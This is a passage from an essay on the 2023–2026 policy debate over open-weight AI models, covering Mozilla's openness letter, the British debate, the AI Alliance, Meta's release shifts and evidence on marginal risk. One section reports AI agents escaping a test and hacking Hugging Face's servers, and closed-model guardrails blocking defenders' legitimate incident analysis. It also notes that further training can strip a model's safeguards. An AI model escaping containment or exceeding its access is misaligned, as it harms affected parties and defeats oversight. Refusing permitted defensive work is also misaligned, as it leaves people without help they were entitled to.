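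These figures don't rule out an open-weight model above 10^26, because many developers publish too little for anyone to estimate their compute. A company could also cross the line by publishing the weights of an older closed model such as Grok-3. By then the model might be well behind the best ones available, but under a compute threshold it would count as a greater concern than a newer, more capable open model trained with a fraction of the compute.

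## The October 2023 joint statement on openness and the British debate

On 31 October 2023, the day after Biden signed his executive order on AI, Mozilla published an open letter, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The statement argued that openness makes AI safer and should be a global priority. Ministers and company heads were about to meet at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit, where the British government wanted them to discuss the dangers of the most powerful models.

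### What the signatories asked for

They wanted investment in approaches ranging "from open source to open science", with three aims:

- to learn about AI's capabilities and harms sooner, by making independent research possible;
- to increase public scrutiny, by helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems;
- to lower the barriers facing newcomers who want to build AI responsibly.

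Only the last of these clearly conflicts with licensing, because a licence is itself a barrier to newcomers. The aim of helping regulators could even have suited a licensing agency. Officials who monitor large AI systems need a way to identify them, and training compute is the obvious measure. The signatories mentioned neither licences nor compute thresholds, although Biden had set a threshold the day before.

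The signatories admitted that malicious people can abuse open models and that "ill-equipped developers" can deploy them badly, but said that closed products have the same problems and that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". They cited no studies for this, and in 2023 there were few to cite. People misuse both kinds of model, but this doesn't show that both are equally dangerous. The signatories also did not address the fact that a company can correct or withdraw a closed model but not an open one. They treated access and scrutiny as the same thing, but a company can let vetted researchers examine a model without giving it to everybody, an option Blumenthal and Hawley had asked Meta about in June.

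The signatories most strongly criticized the idea that "tight and proprietary control" of foundation models is the only way to protect society, calling it "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Hardly anyone in the licensing debate had taken that position. Anderljung and colleagues thought open release could be an important public good, and Altman had told the Senate that he wanted to leave most open-source projects alone.

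The signatories also warned that rushing towards "the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power and hurt competition and innovation, but they did not specify which kind was wrong. Both supporters of a carefully designed licence for a few very powerful models and opponents of all licensing could therefore have signed.

A week later, Mozilla itself was more outspoken and took positions that the letter had not committed its signatories to. In *A Third Way on AI* (2023), Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, and a co-author complained that people at the summit had made "nods" towards licensing language models, and quoted Kapoor and Narayanan's view that licensing would increase concentration. They wanted rules that hold companies accountable for harm, stronger enforcement of competition law, and support for open source. They also conceded that companies can use openness to consolidate their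 own power, and linked to the paper by Widder and colleagues.

### Who signed

Over 1,500 people had signed by the time Surman's post appeared on 7 November. In late 2025 the total was 1,821, so more than four-fifths of the signatures came in the first week.

Many of the most prominent signatories had a commercial interest in open models. They included Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, and three people from Mistral, among them Arthur Mensch and Cédric O, who were lobbying against the EU's rules for foundation models that autumn. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, which organised the protest letter to Biden, also signed. Of the first 82 people listed, seven worked for Mozilla or its investment fund. Of the six organisations that had written the July paper on the AI Act, all but GitHub had people among the 82.

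Two serving ministers, Jean-Noël Barrot of France and Audrey Tang of Taiwan, signed the statement. So did some well-known critics of large technology companies. Amba Kak led the AI Now Institute, where a co-author of *Open (For Business)* worked. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had shown that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, had spent years criticising Facebook's part in spreading disinformation in the Philippines.

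Abeba Birhane, a Mozilla fellow, and LAION's Jenia Jitsev both signed the statement. In 2021 Birhane and two colleagues had found pornography and racist slurs in one of LAION's image collections, which they could examine only because LAION had published it. Her case shows why a critic of AI developers might sign, since she could want OpenAI to be as open to inspection as LAION without thinking that either had built its models well.

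The range of signatories made the letter hard to dismiss as corporate lobbying. Many who signed Meta's July statement on Llama 2 had money at stake, but the October letter's signatories included Buolamwini and Ressa, who were clearly not allies of Meta.

The letter could include only what all its signatories would accept, and they were on opposite sides of several disputes. Stefano Maffulli headed the Open Source Initiative, which had rejected Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source. The letter avoided the question by referring to a "dynamic discourse" about what "open" means. Surman welcomed parts of Biden's order, including its consultation on open weights, while Mensch signed Andreessen Horowitz's letter objecting to the order.

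The signatories were most divided over EU regulation. Stella Biderman's EleutherAI and Paul Keller's Open Future had asked for two tiers of binding duties in the July paper. Within three weeks of the letter, Barrot's government joined Germany and Italy in opposing such duties. The letter gave no guidance on Article 28b, and its signatories acknowledged that they held "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released".

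This vagueness helped the companies more than their critics. Meta could cite the letter as support for publishing weights, which it was already doing. Kak and Birhane got a general endorsement of transparency, but no request that Meta publish its training data or let auditors into its offices.

### The quarrel over regulatory capture

The letter was milder than what its signatories were posting that week. On Sunday 29 October LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and, in a passage quoted by Futurism, of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He addressed the post to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three academics who had warned about AI. He wrote that if their "fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he thought they too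 would regard as a catastrophe.

Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". According to Business Insider, he worried that this fear would lead to licensing, which would crush innovation. LeCun did not go as far. He told his followers that he hadn't used the word "lying" and that some of the leaders were genuinely worried, VentureBeat reported. He thought they were wrong, and that a sense of superiority led them to trust themselves, but not the public, with the technology.

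Hassabis replied on the Tuesday, the day Mozilla published its letter. According to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*, he denied seeking regulatory capture and divided the risks of AI into present harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by criminals and hostile states, and a long-term danger that people could lose control of very capable systems. He described misuse as a question of "proliferation" and access, and this was where he and LeCun disagreed. He also wanted the discussion to start before any danger was imminent. DeepMind was closely advising the British government before the summit, so LeCun's worry about influence had some basis, whatever Hassabis's motives.

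Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google that May to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit the idea of a conspiracy by big companies. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes LeCun's response that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their businesses by banning open research and open models. In a later interview, reported in Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks*, Hinton called it a "myth" that he had needed to leave Google to tell the truth. He said that he was 75 and could no longer program well, though leaving did let him talk more freely. He added that nobody can take a company's money without being influenced by it.

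Bengio had argued with LeCun about open models earlier in October, when he compared publishing the weights of powerful systems to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun rejected the comparison, saying that AI is designed to enhance human intelligence. Bengio accepted that no policy could reduce the risk to zero but thought restricting access would limit the harm. In Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), he said that LeCun "doesn't know — nobody knows" whether advanced AI will be safe, and that it was dangerous to claim otherwise without strong evidence. He shared much of LeCun's fear about concentration of power but called it "the number two problem", and he urged governments to listen to independent voices as well as companies.

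A company can exploit a real danger, so its lobbying is weak evidence about whether the danger is real. Hinton and Bengio had no AI company to protect, and LeCun more or less admitted this by using the word "inadvertently". LeCun also worked for a company that would benefit from his preferred policy. The Decoder's *What is the real risk of AI moving forward* argued that he was eminent enough to choose his employer and probably meant what he wrote. The same reasoning applies to Hinton. Companies can also capture regulators to get weak rules, and Meta and Mistral wanted weaker rules for models like theirs.

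The accusation came up again in July 2026, when Hassabis published a plan for an industry-funded watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown if necessary. He warned in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that within 18 months open-source models might carry serious cyber, biological and nuclear threats beyond any government's control. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) discussed his plan alongside proposals from Altman and Amodei, the other two men LeCun had named. It noted that their companies have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, which startups and open-source developers would find much harder. This supports LeCun's prediction about who would ask for such rules, but it doesn't settle whether Hassabis is right about the danger.

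### Competition and safety in British policy

Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, was considering open models before the letter appeared. It began reviewing the market in May and published *AI Foundation Models* (2023) on 18 September. One of its proposed principles was a lasting diversity of business models, "including both open and closed", according to a summary by the legal site Conventus Law. The regulator also listed five things that might make it harder for some firms to compete, including a need for ever larger models or private data, and open-source developers' difficulties with funding and restrictive licences (presumably copyright licences such as Llama 2's, not government permits). A commentary on Mondaq objected that the regulator had offered no evidence that any of the five was likely.

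The principles were not binding, but they gave open developers an argument that did not depend on whether open models were safe. Developers could argue that if a licensing regime drove them out, the market would lose the mix of open and closed models that the regulator wanted.

The summit was mainly about safety. On 1 November, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they warned that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm and called for developers to test these models and be more transparent about them. The declaration did not commit anyone to licensing or a compute threshold, and it did not cover open weights. Surman criticized the summit for relying too heavily on companies regulating themselves.

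Parliament gave openness more attention. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 expert witnesses and received over 900 pages of written evidence, including some from Meta, Hugging Face, OpenUK and Andreessen Horowitz. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), has a chapter called "Open or closed?".

Witnesses mostly argued in their own interest. Moez Draief, who ran Mozilla's AI company, said that open models create a "virtuous circle" because more people can experiment with them. Microsoft and Google generally supported open technology but thought powerful open models needed more guardrails. Getty Images, which sells photographs, warned against "gaps in the fabric of regulations" that might exempt open models. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI Safety Institute, pointed out that developers have fewer ways to recall or fix an open model.

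Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the committee that the government would strongly support open models if they never became more capable than they already were. Like supporters of licensing in the United States, he worried about what the next generation might help malicious users do. He did not explain in that remark how a government would recognise the first model it should not support.

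Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a developer of open models, said that weak competition policy had already produced "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". He wanted the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". The committee's main recommendation on competition came close to this, making market competition an explicit objective but leaving out open innovation. The committee did not want ministers to favour either open or closed models, but said regulation should not "stifle low-risk open access model providers". The qualification "low-risk" matters because someone has to decide which open models meet it.

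The peers called the danger of regulatory capture "real and growing". They said it could result from lobbying, but also from groupthink or from officials who know too little and depend on a few companies for advice. They recommended that officials measure how new policies affect competition, invite outsiders to challenge draft policies, and publish proposed technical standards for consultation. Andreessen Horowitz had warned them about a "government-protected cartel", and OpenUK had also raised the risk of capture. But the committee observed that open and closed developers were both seeking rules that would benefit them. It mentioned both the AI Alliance, newly founded with the backing of Meta and IBM, and the forum led by Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

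The committee used Hogarth as its example of a conflict of interest. He had invested widely in AI companies before the government appointed him in June 2023, and he agreed to sell some holdings. The peers found no sign that his investments had influenced policy, and praised him for accepting a financial loss. They still thought the public had too little information about how the government managed such conflicts.

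The committee's conclusions on safety were less favourable to supporters of open models. It thought the government had focused too narrowly on extreme risks and that fears of human extinction were exaggerated. But it could not rule out a catastrophe within three years, which it defined as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions in damage. It therefore wanted mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact models", because it thought relying on promises from a few firms would be naive. A compulsory test before release is less restrictive than a licence, but if a regulator could block models that failed, the effect on open developers would be much the same.

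The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, spoke at an OpenUK conference the following week. Computing's *'Open source must be part of AI future', Lords committee* quotes her as calling open source "a key part of what UK businesses need to compete and thrive". She also repeated that the government must not take sides.

### Britain without a frontier AI law

Ministers had decided against early legislation before Mozilla's letter appeared. A policy paper in March 2023 had left AI to existing regulators, and on 26 October Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate. In February 2024, days after the Lords report, the government accepted that the developers of the most capable general-purpose models would eventually need binding rules, but it did not propose a bill. It replied to the Lords on 2 May with *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models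 and generative AI'* (2024). Sunak called an election three weeks later and lost.

The new Labour government had promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Ministers would have had to define "most powerful", which would have reopened the argument about thresholds. A high compute threshold would have exempted a group like EleutherAI and might have covered Meta. When the Lords debated the committee's report on 21 November 2024, Lord Vallance responded for Labour, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024). By October 2026 Parliament had still not passed the promised law, so British developers needed no government licence to publish a model's weights, however much compute they had used. But those offering general-purpose models in the EU had to follow the AI Act.

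The campaign deserves little credit for that. Sunak's government wanted to attract AI companies and had independently chosen a light approach, and neither open nor closed developers faced binding duties. The competition authority had also backed a mix of open and closed models six weeks before the letter. Surman had praised a bill that would let the authority set rules in advance for dominant technology firms. It became law in May 2024, but ministers had introduced it in spring 2023, before the letter.

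The Lords report is better evidence of influence, because it cites the witnesses whose arguments it adopted. Open developers and their investors persuaded the committee that licensing and standards could entrench the leading firms, but not that open models were safe enough to be exempt from mandatory tests. The signatories of Mozilla's letter had never agreed among themselves on that point.

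## The AI Alliance and its founders' later course, December 2023 to 2026

On 5 December 2023, three days before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance to promote open AI research and technology. It was the closest thing to a central organization that supporters of open models had in 2023, although many did not join.

### Who joined and who stayed out

The AI Alliance announced 57 founding members and collaborators, including IBM and Meta. Among them were the chip makers AMD, Intel and Cerebras, other large companies such as Dell, Oracle and Sony, and 18 universities. Hugging Face, Stability AI, CERN, NASA and Jeremy Howard's fast.ai also joined. Hugging Face was the only founding member among the six organisations that had written the July paper on the AI Act. EleutherAI, LAION, Mozilla and Mistral were not on the list. The Alliance therefore represented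 companies and universities better than it did the volunteer groups, which had the most to fear from paperwork.

SiliconANGLE's *IBM, Meta and others team up with academia and advocacy groups* (2023) noted that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia were also missing from the Alliance. Lazzaro's *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* (2023) reported that Anthropic was missing too. Most of the absentees sold access to closed models or rented out the computers that ran them. Nvidia sold chips to everyone, but several of its competitors were founding members.

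Darío Gil, IBM's head of research, complained that a year of conversation about AI had centred on "a very small number of institutions". He would not name them but said "You know who" (Weiss, 2023, *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*). He also said that IBM had committed about $100 million over five years to AI research at universities.

Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that existing tools already did much of what the Alliance planned. He thought IBM might gain if other members started using its chips, cloud and software, and doubted that the rest would get much from joining.

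### How much of it was advocacy

The Alliance set itself six objectives, most of them technical or educational. It would develop tests and safety tools, support open foundation models, train people in AI skills and hold events. It also wanted better software for AI chips, which would help AMD, Intel and Cerebras compete with Nvidia and its CUDA software.

The Alliance's only plainly policy-related objective was to produce material informing the public and policymakers about AI's benefits and risks and about "precision regulation". IBM's Christina Montgomery had used the same phrase in May, when she told the Senate she did not think a new agency was needed. The launch announcement did not mention licences or compute thresholds.

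The Alliance also did not commit anyone to publishing a model. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said it would help its members make progress "whether models are shared openly or not". When Lazzaro asked what "open" meant, Sriram Raghavan of IBM said a working group would decide, because there were different degrees of openness. He also said the members' combined research budgets and students gave them a chance to "drive the narrative".

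Advocacy became more prominent once legislators proposed rules that would have affected open models directly. In May 2024 the Alliance opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down any model trained with 10^26 FLOP, or of similar performance, along with every model derived from it. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* argued that a developer has no control over a model that somebody else has downloaded. This objection was sound, and it rested on the same fact that Blumenthal and Hawley had used against Meta in 2023. The senators had concluded that such models were dangerous to release, whereas the Alliance concluded that developers could not meet the requirement.

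The Alliance preferred that California regulate high-risk applications, as Montgomery had recommended to the Senate a year earlier. But it offered amendments in case legislators kept the bill's structure. The amendments would have limited developers' duties to what developers control and added exceptions for open source, while leaving the threshold in place.

To support its case, the Alliance cited the October 2023 joint statement that Mozilla had organised. The signatories had taken no position on thresholds, so the statement was weak support for opposing a particular bill.

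In a June 2025 letter opposing New York's RAISE Act, another bill on frontier models, the AI Alliance (2025) objected to the compute threshold itself. It called a count of FLOP "arbitrary" and "a bad proxy for actual risk", arguing that small, efficient models already competed with the largest. Sara Hooker had made this argument in more detail a year earlier. If it is right, a compute threshold misses some dangerous models and covers some harmless ones, which is a reason to find a better test, but the Alliance did not suggest one in the letter.

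In March, the AI Alliance (2025) had also commented on the Trump administration's planned AI strategy. It wanted federal agencies to prioritise open models where feasible and opposed export controls on them. It argued that open models lower prices and spare small firms the cost of training their own.

The same comment addressed the definition of open source AI, which Raghavan had left to a working group. The Alliance thought it "premature" to adopt a formal definition, although the Open Source Initiative had published one five months earlier. The Alliance instead used "open" for models with public weights and a permissive licence that allowed research and commercial use. It uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, for models it runs itself, but accepts a wider range of licences for members' foundation models, partly because terms requiring "safe and responsible use" are so popular.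 The Open Source Initiative had rejected Llama 2's licence partly because of terms like these.

### Legal form, members and money

The Alliance had no legal identity of its own for its first eighteen months. On 20 June the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two non-profits. One is a research and education laboratory under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code, which covers charities and limits their lobbying. The other is a trade association under section 501(c)(6), which does not limit lobbying. The announcement described the laboratory as registered under 501(c)(3), but in November 2026 a notice on the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page still described its application for that status as pending.

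The trade association takes a harder line than the 2023 launch announcement did. The AI Alliance tells prospective members that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded" and warns of a "major threat" that regulation could block open models. Members pay dues according to their tier. Top-tier members get a seat on the policy steering committee, and second-tier members get a vote for it. Startups and small firms get neither, so the companies that can pay the most have the greatest influence over what the association tells Congress on behalf of open-source AI.

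In mid-2026 the AI Alliance set a target of $2.5 million for that year's policy work. It also hoped to raise $25 million by December, and eventually $100 million, for a fund to support open data, models, tools and governance research. These targets are better evidence of what the Alliance wanted to spend than of what it had. Measured by these targets, advocacy was a small part of its plans, though a trade association could do a lot of lobbying with $2.5 million.

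Membership grew from 57 organisations to more than 180 by June 2025 and to 205, in 29 countries, by July 2026. These are the Alliance's own figures, and because joining its research community is free, the total is a poor measure of how many members do any work.

### What the Alliance has built

In their early technical work, the Alliance's members mainly produced tools and specialised models, including a leaderboard for safety tests, a language model for the semiconductor industry called SemiKong, and a benchmark for AI that analyses satellite and other geographic data. By July 2026 the Alliance had more than 30 open projects, according to Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*.

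In April 2026 the AI Alliance launched Project Tapestry, its most ambitious effort, to train a large open model jointly across several countries. Yann LeCun, who had left Meta and now chaired the startup AMI Labs, became the project's chief science adviser. "Most of the world downloads the result", he said of existing open-weight models. "Almost no one shapes the process." Widder and colleagues had made much the same complaint about Llama in 2023, when LeCun worked for Meta.

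In Tapestry, each site trains a copy of the model on its own data. The sites periodically exchange and merge their weights, so each benefits from what the other copies have learned without any data leaving its site. A country could then adapt the shared model to its own languages and values, and own the result. Tapestry would connect chips that its partners already have, whereas LAION had wanted a central public laboratory.

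The first tests, which finished on 1 September 2026, linked sites in India, Australia and the United States. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page reports mixed results. Halving the number of merges while keeping the total amount of training the same made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing power and finished its data before the Australian site, so it merged only a couple of the Australian site's updates. Training continued when a site lost its connection.

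Further training on culturally specific data changed a model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behavior in open-ended use. In the Senate, LeCun had defended openness mainly as a way to serve every culture, but these tests suggest that giving countries a model to adapt may not be enough to make it behave as they would like.

The Alliance planned a small base model by the end of 2026 and an attempt at frontier scale from summer 2027 at the earliest, if it could find the chips, data and money. A frontier-scale run would raise a new problem for compute thresholds, because Biden's order had required reports from the company developing a model, and the Alliance describes Tapestry as having no single authority over the training run. Regulators could hold the partners jointly responsible, but would first need to agree on which country's rules applied.

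### Meta's changes of policy

In 2026 IBM's head of open AI work, Anthony Annunziata, still chaired the Alliance. But IBM, which sells software and services, never faced a conflict between openness and its commercial interest, so Meta is a better test of whether a commitment to openness can survive one.

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest model. His reasons were openly commercial. Apple's rules had constrained what Meta could build for phones, he did not want to depend on another company's closed system again, and Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models. He also repeated the familiar argument that openness makes models safer. With this release Meta dropped Llama 2's ban on using the model's outputs to improve other companies' models.

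A year later Meta was spending heavily on a new superintelligence team to regain its place among the leading AI developers. In an essay on "personal superintelligence" that July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because such systems would raise new safety concerns. After the reorganisation Meta went back to releasing closed models, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. One of them was Muse Spark, released in April 2026.

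Meta partly reversed course on 10 August 2026 by publishing the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop or a computer with one graphics card. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reports that it carries the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence has none of the restrictions in Llama 2's licence that the Open Source Initiative had objected to. In 2024 Meta had published its largest model under a restrictive licence of its own, but Glimmer was much smaller than the leading models.

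Zuckerberg accompanied the release with a 6,500-word essay arguing against letting a few companies or institutions control superintelligence. He promised to also publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's best model. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that he also said American developers faced more restrictions on training data than foreign ones and wanted the government to reduce them. In 2023 the campaign had mostly asked governments not to add new rules for open models. Zuckerberg was now using open models to argue for looser rules on training data, which would also help Meta's closed models.

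Meta's releases fit its commercial position closely. It gave its best models away while trying to weaken OpenAI, kept them closed when it hoped to lead, and returned to open weights when Chinese companies led that market and businesses were worried about the cost of closed models. The safety concerns of 2025 might explain the closed period equally well, but they less easily explain the promise to publish Muse Spark 1.2, a newer version of a model Meta had kept closed four months earlier. Zuckerberg said that Meta's independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. This would only partly provide the outside check that Senator Warner had asked about in 2023, because the directors would still be Meta's own.

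This shows that EleutherAI or a university could not count on Meta's next model being available. LAION had wanted to end that kind of dependence in March 2023. It does not show that Meta broke a promise, since LeCun had told the Senate that not every model should be open, and Clegg had been equally careful at the Alliance's launch.

Meta's place in the Alliance also became less visible. In June 2025 the Alliance announced that an unnamed Meta representative would co-chair both boards. In April 2026 its *Leadership* page still listed those seats as "to be announced", and by August the Alliance listed no seat for Meta on either board. Meta may still have been a member, since the trade association named it as one in July.

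### Hugging Face under Nvidia

Nvidia, which had stayed out of the Alliance in 2023, confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, a founding member that runs the main website for sharing open models. The Next Web reported that the price was $12.93 billion and that Nvidia promised to leave the platform open. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had told Congress in 2023 that open-source AI helps to check the power of large companies.

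Nvidia has a good commercial reason to keep its promise. Anyone who downloads a model needs chips to run it, so a large supply of free models helps Nvidia sell chips. If Nvidia restricted the site, developers could upload their files elsewhere, and the site would be worth less if they left.

Hugging Face also maintains Transformers, free software that many developers use to run and adapt models. The more likely risk is that Nvidia would make new features work first or best on its own chips, without closing anything. AMD and Intel, which had joined the Alliance partly to get better software for their own chips, could do little to stop it.

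## Whether open weights help or harm security: the evidence from 2023 to 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face's servers. The guardrails on closed models such as Claude Opus blocked the company's analysis of the break-in as if it were an attack, so Hugging Face used open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a public letter that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers. They urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, while acknowledging that they carry "real and distinct risks."

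The signatories of the statement Mozilla published in October 2023 had gone further, calling openness "an antidote, not a poison" for AI safety and security. By the end of 2026, much more evidence was available, and it supported some parts of their argument much better than others.

### The argument for openness

The campaign's security argument began with researchers' access to models. A researcher who can only send questions to a model sees only its answers, and generally needs the weights to find out why it gave them or how it would behave after further training.

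Supporters of open weights also argued that many examiners are better than a few. A company employs a limited number of testers, while anyone can study an open model for faults that the company's staff missed or preferred not to find. Supporters believed secrecy protects very little because determined attackers will find the faults anyway.

The argument ended with Kapoor and Narayanan's point about the risk of depending on a single model. Kapoor and colleagues compare this risk to Meltdown and Spectre, attacks disclosed in 2018 that threatened a large share of the world's computers because so many used Intel or ARM processors. Companies can adapt open models in different ways, so their products should be less likely to share a weakness.

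The evidence for the second step is mixed. The Heartbleed flaw had gone unnoticed in free software that anyone could inspect. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* describes a contest in which OpenAI offered $20,000 in credits to people who reported problems with ChatGPT. It drew more than 1,500 entries, but OpenAI thought they revealed few problems that its own testers hadn't already found. The entrants had no access to the weights, though, so the contest is weak evidence of what they might have found with them.

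An adapted model usually has the same faults as the original, and each business using one must find out about any fix and install it.

### Where the comparison with software fails

Campaigners often supported these claims by pointing to free software. Seger and her co-authors tested the comparison with questions from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe: whether attackers would have got the information anyway, whether they can use it, how many people will help find a solution, whether a good solution exists, and whether it can reach everyone who needs it.

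Most considerations favour publishing a security flaw in a free web server program. Attackers would probably have found it themselves, many programmers can write a patch, the patch usually fixes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it.

Openness affects security differently for a powerful model that can help write malware than for ordinary software. Publishing the weights may give attackers something they could not have built. Developers do not fully understand why a model behaves as it does, so their fixes are often partial, and they cannot install a fix on copies that other people hold. A patch for a web server protects the person who installs it, but a safety update often removes something the model could do, so a criminal would keep the old version.

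Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that openness would increasingly favour attackers as models improved. The balance between attackers and defenders depends on the model, how it is used and which parts the developer publishes.

The comparison with software therefore works for faults that hurt the person running the model, such as a bug in the surrounding code or a tendency to obey instructions hidden in a web page, but not for abilities that let that person hurt somebody else. People still answer concerns about one of these risks with arguments about the other. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that Mazin Gilbert, who heads the Agentic AI Foundation, defended open models at a Lisbon conference by saying that people can fix the flaws they can see. Guillaume Princen of Anthropic had said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition".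 Gilbert is right about a bank that wants to secure its own chatbot, but his answer does little about criminals who use a model to attack the bank.

### The case for withholding some models

Seger and colleagues thought that open-sourcing had so far done much more good than harm, and that the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers. They worried about models "likely to be developed in the near future", which might help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They argued that some of these should not be open, "at least not initially", but that developers could publish them later, once society had better defences.

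They argued that such models could pose extreme risks, that publishing them could make those risks worse overall, and that developers could pursue many of the benefits of openness in less risky ways. They thought publication could increase the risks because a release is irreversible and anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Misuse can also be cheap even when training is expensive. They estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train but only 0.2 to 6 cents to answer a 750-word prompt, and an attacker looking for a single critical weakness in a power grid might not need many answers.

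They also argued that a model capable of causing a catastrophe would still be dangerous after better models had overtaken it, so being a few months behind the frontier would not make it safe to publish.

Seger and colleagues devoted much of their paper to other ways of getting the benefits of openness. A developer could release larger and larger versions through an interface and watch how people used each one. If it had to keep adding safeguards between stages, that would be a good indication that open release would lead to misuse. It could also give vetted researchers deeper access or let them download the model, though LLaMA had leaked quickly after being shared this way. Seger and colleagues recognised that a company choosing its own auditors might pick friendly ones. They wanted governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough, with licensing among the options.

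These alternatives would suit a planned university research project better than they would have suited Hugging Face in July 2026. A company investigating a break-in needs a model that will do the work immediately, and it may have to keep the evidence on its own machines. A closed developer could approve some defenders in advance, but it would have to guess which ones would need help.

### Measuring marginal risk

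Seger and colleagues compared open release with controlled access. Kapoor and colleagues thought that much of the debate lacked a clear comparison of any kind, and in February 2024 they proposed a six-step procedure for estimating marginal risk. They applied it to the use of AI to find weaknesses in software:

1. Define the threat. Individual hackers, small groups or governments use a model to find vulnerabilities that they can exploit.
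2. Assess the risk without open models. Attackers already had automated tools, some of them free. They also need only one weakness, while a defender has to worry about all of them.
3. Assess the existing defences. Companies use several layers of protection, scan their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The researchers knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used one for this purpose. A closed model was not an obvious barrier either, since its provider can't easily tell whether someone asking about flaws in a program is its owner or a thief. When they showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 code with a known vulnerability, both spotted it.
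5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders can run the same models on their own code, and they know their own systems better.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. The sixth step matters most for later events because it lists the conditions under which that conclusion would no longer hold.

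"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) reviewed seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six were incomplete. Four gave no evidence of marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing technology already poses. A study of personalised scam emails did not consider whether the messages would get past email services' existing filters. A disinformation study showed that models made writing cheaper, but did not show that writing was the main expense, and running convincing fake accounts and avoiding detection may cost far more. A study of pandemic viruses did not compare a model's help with what people could find on the internet, and two later studies that did so found no significant advantage. The only complete analysis concerned AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

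Seger and colleagues' paper was one of the six, and was assessed on its discussion of malware. It gave no examples of attacks that open models had made possible, and it did not compare open models with closed models or web searches. But Seger and colleagues were mainly worried about future models, for which nobody could have given such examples. Kapoor and colleagues accepted that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong.

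The main difficulty with using marginal risk to guide policy is that evidence of harm may arrive too late, because nobody can reverse a release. But if regulators act without evidence, they could block useful models for no reason. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot deal with "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody has thought of.

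Campaigners and officials adopted the idea of marginal risk anyway. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, set out the six steps for assessing it, and the US government used it in its 2024 report on open weights. In March 2024, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in regulating the publication of open models. Mozilla also planned to rebut arguments based on "unknown unknown" security risks, which the six steps don't cover.

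*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. It adds that a comparison on the day of release cannot settle how much harm a model will do, because users can train it further afterward.

### What researchers did with the weights

The campaign's best evidence comes from research that used open models. Kapoor and colleagues list 11 examples, four of them on safety, security or privacy. One showed that a small amount of further training could undo a model's safety training. Others examined how to stop a model revealing sensitive information and how to verify what data a developer had used. An interpretability study traced which internal parts of a small version of GPT-2 it uses to complete a particular kind of sentence.

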